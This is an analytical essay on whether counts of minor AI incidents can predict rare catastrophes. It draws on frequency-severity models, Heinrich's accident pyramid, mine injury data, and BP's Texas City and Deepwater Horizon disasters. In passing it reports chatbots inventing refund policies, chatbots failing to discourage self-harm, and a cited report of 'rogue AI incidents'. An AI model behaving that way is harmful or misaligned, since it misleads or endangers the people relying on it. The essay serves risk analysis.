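# Heavy-tailed severity and the inference from AI incidents to rare catastrophes

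## From minor AI incidents to catastrophes: what is being inferred

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Public databases list thousands of them, from chatbots that invented refund policies to scammers who used cloned voices. Hardly any are catastrophes, meaning events orders of magnitude more severe than most recorded incidents. Yet insurers pricing AI cover and regulators deciding how strict to be need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is, and counts of small incidents are the most readily available data. People in industrial safety, nuclear power and finance have long asked whether such counts carry any statistical information about very large events, but for AI the question is new and mostly open.

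Insurers define catastrophes by financial loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) puts catastrophic losses at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and "catastrophe" has that meaning below unless another threshold is given. Insurers have seen few AI claims near that size. Businesses rank AI second among their risks, but it is not in the top 20 in insurance claims data, according to an Allianz Commercial report covered in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). This is partly because insurers file many AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability. Still, the cases Allianz singled out, such as vehicle accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems, could cost the industry about $100 million, according to the company's announcement (*Allianz*, 2026, carried by LiveNews.co.nz). An insurer asked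 to cover a $500 million loss has to extrapolate from smaller losses or decline. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes the industry as pulling back.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws on reporting AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents but does not require authorities to pool or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Anyone who wants to count small incidents therefore has to use public databases, which draw mainly on the news.

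### What the databases hold

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, had reached entry number 1828 by mid-November 2026. Its editors collect news coverage and combine reports of the same event into one entry (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Entries are arriving faster. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026 and, in a later roundup, 148 for May to July.

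Each entry consists of a number, a headline and the reports, and adds one to the count regardless of severity. Entry 1825 covers a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall, injuring no one. Entry 1824 covers a Taiwanese ring that, prosecutors allege, used voice-changing software in romance scams and took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people.

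The number of incident entries can differ greatly from the amount of harm they describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the number of harmful conversations described in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described harm to many users.

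The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automatic collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. Language models search the world's news for events that fit the OECD's definitions, then fill in each entry's title, summary, country, industry, type of harm, severity and who was affected. The total includes both incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which "could plausibly lead" to it, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Of nine entries dated 2 December 2026, six were hazards, and one of those was Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI might wipe out humanity. Another entry from the same day, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement over pirated books, meets the insurers' monetary threshold for a catastrophe, though it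 is probably not what most people who worry about AI catastrophes have in mind.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's tracker takes all its events from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model labels about 1,600 of the database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity (from negligible to catastrophic). A pattern that appears in both the tracker and the database therefore counts as evidence only once.

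### The frequency-severity model

Actuaries split the problem into how often incidents happen and how bad they are. Incidents arrive at some rate, λ per year. Each one draws a severity S, the size of its harm, which an analyst may measure in money, in deaths or as a step on an ordered scale. The chance that S is greater than a given size s is the exceedance probability, P(S > s). With s set at the threshold for a catastrophe,

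catastrophes per year = λ × P(S > s)

Suppose there are 500 incidents a year and one in 10,000 passes the threshold. That gives 0.05 catastrophes a year, or one every twenty years on average. If incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

Most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies the frequency-severity model to frontier AI. In this model, N(t) is the number of events up to time t and Z is the loss from each event. The paper gives the exponential distribution as one simple case for the losses.

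Of the two factors, λ is easier to estimate, since in principle it only requires counting incidents. The probability that an incident exceeds the catastrophe threshold is hard to estimate because few or no incidents have ever done so. The analyst has to fit a curve to the smaller severities and extrapolate far beyond the data, and the result depends heavily on the choice of curve.

A power-law distribution and an exponential distribution can match on everyday losses, with 10% of the incidents above $100,000 also exceeding $1 million in both.

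| Loss greater than | Power law (α = 1) | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 100% | 100% |
| $1 million | 10% | 10% |
| $10 million | 1% | 1 in 100 billion |
| $100 million | 0.1% | 1 in 10^111 |

Under the power law, the probability of exceeding a given loss falls by a factor of ten each time the loss grows tenfold. Under the exponential, it falls by a factor of ten for every additional $900,000, which happens eleven times between $100,000 and $10 million. An insurer that sees 100 incidents above $100,000 a year would therefore expect a loss above $10 million once a year under the power law and once in a billion years under the exponential.

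A severity distribution has a heavy tail if its exceedance probability falls more slowly than any exponential. The standard example is the power law, whose exceedance probability falls as severity to the power −α. The tail exponent α is 1 here, and the smaller it is, the more the largest events dominate the total harm.

The exponential is easy to rule out. The two curves agree at $1 million, but 33% of the incidents exceed $300,000 under the power law and 60% under the exponential, so a hundred well-measured losses would usually be enough to tell them apart. Other curves stay much closer to a power law over the range of the data and diverge from it only beyond that range.

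Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, carried out the whole inference from minor events to catastrophes for cyber insurance. Only four cyber events between 2020 and 2024 cost $1 billion or more, the paper's threshold for a catastrophe, which is far too few to fit a curve. So they had a language model search insurance claims from those years for smaller events that hit at least two organisations, and found more than 150. Insurance limits and deductibles hide the true loss, so they measured an event's size by its number of victims, with a correction for years in which they had fewer claims. A power law was a plausible fit, with events becoming five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size.

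The largest event in five years of data represents an event that happens about once in five years. If each tenfold increase in size makes events five to seven times rarer, an event a hundred times larger should be 25 to 49 times rarer, or once in 125 to 245 years. Henderson and colleagues estimate once in 206 years, with a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion.

### Four premises

An estimate of this kind, for cyber or for AI, needs four things to be true:

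1. Small incidents and catastrophes share causes, so that a world with more of one has more of the other.
2. The analyst knows the shape of the severity distribution far beyond the largest recorded incident.
3. The process is stationary, meaning that neither the event rate nor the severity distribution changes between the years of the record and the years of the forecast.
4. The record is long enough, and representative enough, to show what the process produces.

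Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on shared causes, calling it "the key move" of their work to assert that small and large cyber events follow one distribution. The assumption has some support there, since a bad software update can disable ten companies or ten thousand by the same route. It is harder to justify for AI. The Toyooka bus crash and an AI-assisted biological attack have very little in common, and a thousand more such crashes would be no reason to expect the attack. If an analyst pools them, the estimated risk of catastrophe rises and falls with the number of minor crashes. That estimate may be far too high, or it may be too low if the catastrophe would come from a kind of failure that has not happened yet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that new capabilities can emerge after a model's release and create types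 of incident that nobody anticipated. The best-known version of the shared-cause premise comes from industrial safety, which has a supposed ratio of 300 accidents without injury to 29 minor injuries to one major injury.

Small losses can also add up to a catastrophe if they happen together. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once, though each loss might be modest. Estimates based on a record that lists these losses separately, as if they were independent, will understate the risk of catastrophe. This is a good reason to count each event with all its victims, as Henderson and colleagues do, rather than count individual claims.

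Reasonable assumptions about the shape of the tail can produce errors in either direction, even within one dataset. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post on events that killed a sizeable share of a population, fits a power law with α close to 1 to events with death rates of 1% or more. The fit gives 0.02 events a year at a 1% death rate and 0.002 at 10%. The law breaks down below 1%. At a death rate of 0.1%, it gives 0.2 events a year, but the historical figure is 0.08. An analyst who had only the events between 0.1% and 1% would see the rate fall fourfold over that range. Assuming another fourfold drop would give 0.005 events a year at 10%, which is 2.5 times the fitted rate. A second analyst who assumed α = 1 from theory and extrapolated from the historical rate at 0.1% would get 0.0008, which is 40% of the fitted rate.

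There is direct evidence that AI incidents do not come from a stationary process. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of AI Incident Database entries about fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness shrank. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting worse, and compare the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. They add that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months, too fast for actuarial models fitted to past losses. Past incidents will understate future risk if severity is growing and overstate it if developers are fixing the failures that make up the record, and both can happen at once for different kinds of harm.

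Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use AI and how often a given amount of use does harm. Only the last of these shows whether the technology is becoming more dangerous, though the expected number of catastrophes also depends on the amount of use. More press attention raises the count without changing the rate of harm or the expected number of catastrophes. If journalists cover every large loss but only one small loss in ten, small losses are underrepresented, so a curve fitted to all the data slopes too gently and the extrapolation comes out too high. If companies keep their worst cases quiet, it comes out too low. Some large cases also surface late. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four incidents, two of which it rated critical, and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*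 that the company had taken months to discover or disclose those two.

Any of the four premises can fail on its own, and that can be enough to ruin the estimate. In the example of the two curves, even if the premises about causes, stability and the record all held, choosing the wrong curve would still change the estimated chance of a $10 million loss by a factor of a billion.

Some people who model AI insurance decline to make the inference. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses public incident records to check what kinds of loss occur and how large they can get, but does not estimate claim rates from them. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) reports no loss data on AI catastrophes for estimating how strongly extreme losses occur together, and proposes cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents as stand-ins. This still relies on a form of the shared-causes premise,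 because cloud outages are useful stand-ins only if AI systems fail in a similar way.

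## The accident pyramid of Heinrich and Bird

H. W. Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, reported in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Trainers draw these numbers as a triangle or pyramid with the major injury at the top. For decades, many safety managers took this to mean that preventing enough near misses and minor injuries would also prevent deaths. If they were right, we could learn a good deal about large accidents by counting small ones. Below, "catastrophe" means an accident that kills several people at once, which is more severe than any category in the published pyramids.

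### Where the ratios came from

Nobody can find the data behind Heinrich's ratio, so it can't be checked. Manuele (2011) reports in *Reviewing Heinrich* that he looked for the files and asked Dan Petersen about them. Petersen, who had co-written a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, replied that he and his co-author had worked entirely from the earlier editions.

In the first three editions of his book, Heinrich mentions only an "interesting and absorbing study" as the basis for the 300-29-1 ratio. In the fourth, published 28 years after the first, he says the study covered more than 5,000 cases. By his own ratio, over 4,500 of those would have to be accidents in which nobody was hurt, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents. Popular accounts often say the ratio is based on 75,000 accident reports. Heinrich did use 12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners, but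 Manuele shows that they were the basis for a different finding, that workers' unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents.

Heinrich knew how poor the insurance records were. *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper he wrote for actuaries two years before the book, describes a worker who takes the guard off a lathe against orders and gets hurt. The insurer would file the case under machines, lathes and gears, without recording why it happened. Heinrich concluded that the industry's "cause-of-accident code" did not record causes. Such records could hardly have shown him that small and large accidents share causes.

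Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents in the ratio from one edition to the next. In the first edition, he said they all had the same cause. In the second, he instead called them similar and "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involved the same person. He never explained the changes or mentioned new data. Manuele points out that the later wording implies that a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey has a 10-in-11 chance of no injury.

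Heinrich's term "major injury" also covers much milder cases than it suggests. He meant any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and by "minor injury" he meant a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. Manuele describes a safety director who thought his company had confirmed the ratio because it had one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year. By Heinrich's definitions, all 31 cases count as major injuries. So even an exact 300-29-1 ratio would not provide an estimate of deaths, let alone catastrophes.

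Frank Bird, director of engineering services at the Insurance Company of North America, had far more data. He analysed 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies in 21 industrial groups, covering more than 3 billion hours of work, according to his colleagues Germain and Clark (2007). His 1969 ratio was one major injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 near misses. Some of the incidents came from 4,000 hours of confidential interviews by trained supervisors, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

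A sample that large gives a precise average, but the average need not hold at any one company. Bird's earlier seven-year study of 90,000 incidents at Lukens Steel, where he ran safety before moving to the insurer, found 100 minor injuries for each disabling one, ten times as many as in the later ratio. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) collects several more ratios, including British ones from the Health and Safety Executive.

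| Data | Minor injuries per serious injury | Events without injury per serious injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heinrich, 1931 | 29 | 300 |
| Bird, Lukens Steel, 1959–65 | 100 | 500 |
| Bird, 297 companies, 1969 | 10 | 630 |
| Fletcher, 50 plants, 1972 | 19 | 175 |
| Food manufacturing, Britain | 5 | 48 |
| Oil production, Britain | 4 | 126 |
| Hospital, Britain | 10 | 195 |
| Construction, Britain | 56 | 3,569 |

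The ratios vary partly because each researcher drew the line between minor and serious in a different place, and Bird's steelworks figure counts only property damage in the last column. But the four British rows use the same categories, and the number of events without injury per serious injury is still 74 times as high in construction as in food manufacturing. Taxis and colleagues looked for a Heinrich ratio in medication errors and found no fixed one either.

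### Three claims in one picture

People who use the pyramid usually have one or more of these claims in mind:

1. Small and large accidents occur in a fixed ratio.
2. Small and large accidents have the same causes.
3. Cutting small accidents cuts large ones in proportion.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A factory can have the same ratio every year simply because it does the same mix of work. The claim about proportional cuts is the one that matters to a safety manager, and to anyone who concludes from a fall in incidents that catastrophes have become less likely.

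Proportional cuts require a constant escalation probability, meaning that every minor event has the same chance of becoming a catastrophe. Suppose hazard 1 produces n₁ minor events a year, each with escalation probability p₁, and so on for the other hazards. Then

expected catastrophes per year = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

If all the p's are equal, this is just p times the total count, and halving the count halves the expected catastrophes no matter which events disappear. If the p's differ, it matters a great deal which events disappear. Take a site with two hazards:

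| | Minor events a year | Escalation probability | Expected catastrophes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard A | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Hazard B | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,010 | | 0.6 |

Halving A reduces minor events by about 50%, from 1,010 to 510, but reduces expected catastrophes by only about 8%, from 0.6 to 0.55. Halving B removes only five minor events, too few to notice in the total, but reduces expected catastrophes by 42%.

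Minor events and expected catastrophes can even move in opposite directions. If A halves while B doubles, minor events fall by 49% and expected catastrophes rise by 75%.

Before any hazard is cut, the site has one expected catastrophe per 1,683 minor events. If nothing changed, it would show roughly that ratio over a long enough period, and a manager could reasonably call the ratio stable. But the ratio is an average over the two hazards, so it changes if the manager uses it to decide what to fix and then cuts one hazard more than the other. After the cut to A, it is one per 927.

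Proportional cuts work if a safety programme reduces every hazard by the same share, but that seems unlikely in practice. A manager whose bonus depends on the total count has an incentive to work on A, because most of the events occur there.

Shared causes are also not enough to infer the rate of severe accidents from minor ones, because the chance of death can still depend on the setting. A worker who trips over a badly stored cable is more likely to die beside an open lift shaft than on a shop floor. Manuele, who rejects the pyramid, allows that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where there is a source of high energy, such as moving vehicles or live electrical contacts. Pyramids restricted to a single hazard are easier to defend than one for all accidents, because the accidents they pool have more similar chances of becoming severe.

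### What happened as minor injuries fell

US national statistics do not show large accidents falling in proportion to small ones. Private employers recorded 3.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2015, according to Insurance Journal (2016). By 2024 the rate had fallen 23% to 2.3, the lowest since the series began in 2003, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported. Over the same years the rate of fatal injuries fell 3%, from 3.4 to 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers, according to the bureau's *Fatal work injuries down in 2024*. A proportional fall would have brought it to 2.6, or about 4,000 deaths in 2024, but there were 5,070.

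The injury rate stayed at 2.3 in 2025. The bureau publishes data on deaths separately and later, so 2024 is the latest year available for comparison.

The two series differ in coverage, since the injury rate covers private industry and the death rate covers all workers. The death rate also includes some deaths that have little to do with industrial hazards. EHS Today's *Fatal Occupational Injuries Decline Second Year in Row* (2026) attributes much of the 2024 decline to a fall in deaths from harmful substances or environments, from 820 to 687, largely because of fewer drug and alcohol overdoses. That fall of 133 is well over half of the total drop of 213 deaths.

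A bigger problem is that employers report their own injuries, and a sprained back is much easier to leave out than a death. In *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, Gelman (2026) asks whether the people and systems behind the injury figures can still detect what happens in warehouses and nursing homes. If they miss more than they used to, true injuries have fallen by less than 23%, and the comparison is weaker evidence against the pyramid. The comparison would still be a reason not to infer the risk of death from recorded injuries, because these can fall without workplaces getting safer.

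Underreporting may also explain an odd result from construction. Mendeloff and Burns found in 2013 that US states with low rates of non-fatal injuries had high death rates, and vice versa. Handling small risks safely is unlikely to kill people, so a plausible explanation is that the more dangerous states underreport injuries. Rebbitt notes that underreporting is also the main explanation offered for why injuries have fallen so much faster than deaths since the 1990s.

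Manuele compares small and large insurance claims from a single source, the National Council on Compensation Insurance, using inflation-adjusted figures for 1999 and 2003. Claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell by only about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 by about a fifth as much. We would expect this pattern if employers mostly dealt with hazards like A. The evidence isn't conclusive, because workers may also have stopped filing some small claims, but it is hard to reconcile with severe accidents falling in proportion to minor ones.

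The oil and gas industry had a similar experience. In a 2010 conference paper, *The Heinrich Accident Triangle*, Anderson and Denkl argued that Heinrich's numbers held only for large datasets covering a broad range of activities. They wrote that the industry's progress on reducing deaths had stalled for five to eight years while minor accidents fell substantially, and they blamed the attention to minor accidents for the stall. BP's injury rates before the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon disasters are the most famous example of this pattern. Even DNV, the Norwegian company that bought Bird's institute in 1991, had changed its mind by 2004. In a bulletin that Manuele quotes, it told clients that managing small incidents well improves the small-incident rate, while the rate of major accidents "stays the same, or even slightly increases".

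Heinrich still has defenders, but their claims are more modest. LoMastro, quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, says that Heinrich never meant his numbers as statistical data. That answers the complaint about the missing files, but it leaves no number to extrapolate from. Paul Difford, in a reply to Manuele, objected that no one has shown Heinrich to be wrong. This is true, as one would expect when the data are gone. Difford also rejects the claim that reducing minor accidents reduces serious ones in proportion, and he thinks a universal ratio would not apply to any specific company. He wants to keep Heinrich's advice to look for common causes when investigating accidents.

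Rebbitt's defence is the most practical. He thinks each company has its own ratio, which it can track over a rolling 12 months. If the number of near-miss reports per injury suddenly changes at one site, or looks odd at one contractor, something has changed there, quite possibly the reporting. This use of ratios seems sensible because it requires only that a company's ratio be fairly steady in normal times, and a manager can learn from a change without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

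### Deaths and injuries in US mines

National trends combine thousands of different workplaces, but researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health could follow individual mines because American mines must report accidents to a regulator under a fixed identification number. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used reports from 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) presented the same data for readers in the mining industry and added a breakdown of causes.

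The breakdown is a real version of the two-hazard example. Handling materials caused about 34,000 of the injuries that made miners miss work or restricted their duties, a third of the total. It is not among the ten leading causes of death, so it killed at most about ten people in 13 years. Powered haulage, which covers moving vehicles and conveyors, caused about 10,000 such injuries and roughly 220 deaths. Haulage therefore caused one death for every 45 injuries, compared with fewer than one for every 3,300 from handling materials. Halving materials-handling injuries would have reduced the total number of such injuries by 17% and deaths by less than 1%.

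The mix of causes is different again for near misses. Roof falls made up 73% of reported events without injury but 9% of deaths, while haulage made up 0.4% of these events and 29% of deaths. This is at least partly because the counts in the pyramid's bottom layer depend on the reporting rules as much as on the mines. Mines must report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurts nobody, but the regulator's list of reportable events has no entry for a truck that just misses a miner.

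Studies disagree on whether accidents of different severity have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite Wright and van der Schaaf, who found consistent causes across severity levels on British railways, and Saloniemi and Oksanen, who found that causes differed by severity. In the late 1980s, Taubitz, the global safety director at General Motors, noticed that the exposures that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. He told Safety+Health that Heinrich's triangle was "a huge barrier" when he tried to persuade senior management.

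Yorio and Moore mainly asked whether a mine with more small incidents in one year is more likely to have a death the next. At least one death occurred in 668 mine-years. For each type of incident, they estimated an odds ratio, the factor by which one additional incident multiplies the odds of a death in the following year. With events this rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same. They first tested each type on its own, then put all four into one model that also controlled for the hours worked at the mine.

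| Incident in the previous year | Number, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio, on its own | Odds ratio, with controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with days lost or restricted | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The drop is mostly due to mine size. A mine with 500 workers has more bruises and more deaths than a mine with five, even if the two are equally safe. Mines that went on to have a death averaged 5.48 lost-day injuries in the year before, compared with 0.53 at other mines. That is a tenfold difference, but per hour worked it is only about twofold. In the model with controls, doubling a mine's hours multiplies the odds of a death by about 1.7, while one more lost-day injury raises them by about 1%, which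 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Controlling for hours explains only part of the drop. The second model also includes all four incident types together, and mines with many lost-day injuries tend to have many other reportable injuries, so the model divides the same association with deaths among them. Yorio and Moore also worry that controlling for hours could hide some of a real effect, and Moore and colleagues treat the two sets of results as upper and lower bounds. But we would already expect more deaths at a big mine than at a small one, and the second set of results is much closer to what a count of minor injuries adds to that expectation.

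A permanently disabling injury still raises the odds of a death by 37% after controlling for hours worked. Yorio and Moore also sorted mines by total working days lost or restricted. Mines with more than 100 days had 17 times the odds of a death compared with mines that had none, and 2.7 times after controlling for hours. Mines with 1 to 16 days were no different from mines with none after the same control. The more serious of the small events therefore provide most of the useful information, and the mildest injuries, which make up the wide part of Heinrich's pyramid, add little.

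Events without injury also kept a small but significant effect. Yorio and Moore suggest that these events may resemble fatal accidents more than most minor injuries do. About three-quarters were falls of rock from a roof or face, which could easily have killed someone underneath.

It is harder to explain why disabling injuries predict deaths. Nearly half of these injuries came from handling materials, which hardly ever killed anyone in these mines. Moore and colleagues suggest that safety culture may link the two, because a mine that neglects one hazard tends to neglect others. They conclude that efforts to reduce minor events should also reduce deaths, by an unknown proportion, even if the two have different causes.

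The regressions do not establish this, because the researchers observed which mines had deaths and did not test what happens when a mine deliberately lowers its injury count. If careless management causes both hand injuries and deaths, better management will reduce both, but new gloves will reduce only the hand injuries. "An unknown proportion" is also a much weaker claim than the fixed ratios in Heinrich's pyramid, since it gives a risk modeller the direction of the effect but not its size.

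The mine studies also provide little evidence about catastrophes. Both papers recorded only whether each mine had any deaths in a given year, partly so that one disaster could not dominate the results. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, therefore counts the same as one miner's fatal fall. Of the 772 deaths in the data, 87% were in accidents that killed one person. The odds ratios relate injuries to the odds of a year with at least one death and don't measure how many people die.

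Dust explosions, for example, caused about 9% of the deaths but are not among the ten leading causes of lost-day injuries. A mine could nearly eliminate lost-day injuries while its managers learned almost nothing about dust explosions. They would learn more from the roughly 850 dust explosions in the data that injured nobody.

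## Falling injury rates before Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11. Both were catastrophes in the sense used for the pyramid, accidents that kill several people at once. Both workplaces had very good injury records, which reassured senior managers and would have led anyone who judged danger by the bottom layers of the pyramid to expect catastrophes elsewhere.

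After Texas City, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety deals with slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other hazards that mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, overpressure, corrosion and equipment failures that can end in a fire, an explosion or a toxic release. Personal safety measures such as gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they don't stop a tower full of petrol components from overflowing.

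### Texas City's injury record

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that the Texas City refinery's injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. The rate was also improving. In July 2004 the refinery's managers presented a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance "may be the best ever".

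The injury rate is per 100 full-time workers, as in the national statistics. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, leaves deaths out of it. BP included them but gave a death the same weight as any other injury. Three people died in accidents at the refinery in 2004. About 1,800 employees and 800 contractors worked there in March 2005, and in a workforce of that size three deaths add only about 0.1 to the rate, an increase that three fewer sprained ankles would offset.

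Accidents at the refinery killed 23 workers in the 30 years before the explosion. If the workforce was about 2,600 throughout, the death rate was 29 per 100,000 workers a year, roughly nine times the US rate for 2024. The site may have employed more people in earlier decades, but its workforce would have had to be about nine times as large for its death rate to match the US rate.

The Baker Panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety at its US refineries. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told the Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

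Three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000 led to a British government investigation. In 2004, three senior BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons. They warned that measures such as days away from work are not good indicators of process safety.

### Earlier releases and bad start-ups

The explosion happened while operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, and it was faulty. Shortly after 1 p.m. it indicated 7.9 feet of liquid when there were 158. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and the liquid ran into a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency discharges with a stack open to the air. It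 shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

The Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier serious incidents involving the same blowdown system between 1994 and 2004. Two were fires, and the other six released flammable vapour that formed a cloud at or near ground level. One of these releases, in February 1994, closely resembled the disaster. Operators overfilled another tower in the same unit while a faulty level instrument gave them false readings, and a large amount of vapour came out of the stack but did not ignite.

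BP's databases omitted three of the eight incidents and listed the other five only as environmental releases. It is unclear how many were investigated, because the Chemical Safety Board's report gives the number as zero, two and three in different places.

The tower's earlier start-ups were another warning. In more than three-quarters of those over the previous five years, the liquid rose above the range of the level instrument, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The refinery's computers recorded this, but operators did not report it and managers did not review it. BP had a program for flagging departures from safe operating limits, but nobody had set an upper limit for the level in this tower or switched on the program's reports to managers.

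These events would have affected the injury rate only if somebody got hurt. They were still small events in the ordinary sense, and they were closely connected to the explosion.

Measures for the whole refinery were getting worse too. Losses of containment, meaning leaks and other releases, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the refinery's completion rate for process-safety action items fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. At the end of 2004, it had completed only 33% of the action items from incident investigations.

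The refinery also had three major accidents in 2004. In March a furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. In May a contractor fell to his death inside a tower. In September hot water and steam burned three workers who were opening a pipe, killing two of them. The fire and the steam burns were process safety accidents, but managers mainly blamed workers' attitudes to rules and personal risk. A report from BP's refining division to the group chief executive praised "real advancements" in safety that year and did not mention any of the three accidents.

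Some of this evidence looks stronger in hindsight than it would have at the time. The Chemical Safety Board examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews, and a search that thorough would probably find overdue repairs at any large refinery. The start-up figures are less open to this objection because they come from computer records of five years of start-ups, whether or not anyone had thought them important. Texas City also ranked 79th out of 82 refineries in the country for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is not down for maintenance. This measures reliability rather than danger, but failing equipment was a large part of the danger at Texas City.

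People at the refinery had also feared a serious accident. The Telos Group, a consultancy that surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004, reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". An outsider who saw only the injury rate would have missed the good reasons for worry in the survey and the leak figures.

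### The Deepwater Horizon's seven good years

Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the Deepwater Horizon and supplied it and most of its crew to BP. By April 2010 the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, one that keeps a worker off the job. Two BP executives and two from Transocean visited on 20 April, the day of the blowout, and praised the crew for this record. Transocean had also won safety awards that relied on injury data.

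During their tour, the visitors walked into the drilling cabin while the crew was puzzling over a pressure test meant to show whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. The cement was not holding them back, but the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig eventually decided that the well had passed, and it blew out a few hours later.

As at Texas City, there had been more relevant warnings. On 8 March 2010 the crew took about half an hour to notice a "kick", an unplanned flow of oil or gas into the well. They regained control, but the drill pipe got stuck and they had to drill around it. Nobody was hurt, so the safety record was unaffected. On 20 April the crew again missed a flow into the well, this time for roughly 40 minutes, and by the time they reacted, gas was already rising toward the rig.

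*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the oil spill, describes the other warning, a near miss on another Transocean rig in the North Sea in December 2009. That crew had also tested a barrier in the well, decided it was sound, and begun replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater. The barrier failed and mud poured onto the rig floor, but the crew closed the well in time. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but they never reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

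These two events would be hard to turn into a probability. Kicks are fairly common in exploratory drilling, and one slow response does not establish a rate. The North Sea case is more useful for identifying how a blowout could happen than for estimating how often one would. Still, unlike seven years without a lost-time injury, both events provide some evidence about well control.

Even the Deepwater Horizon disaster barely affected Transocean's injury statistics. The company told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", as measured by its rate of recordable incidents and their potential severity. It paid executives two-thirds of their target safety bonus. After an outcry, the executives donated the money to a fund for the victims' families.

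### How injury rates mislead managers

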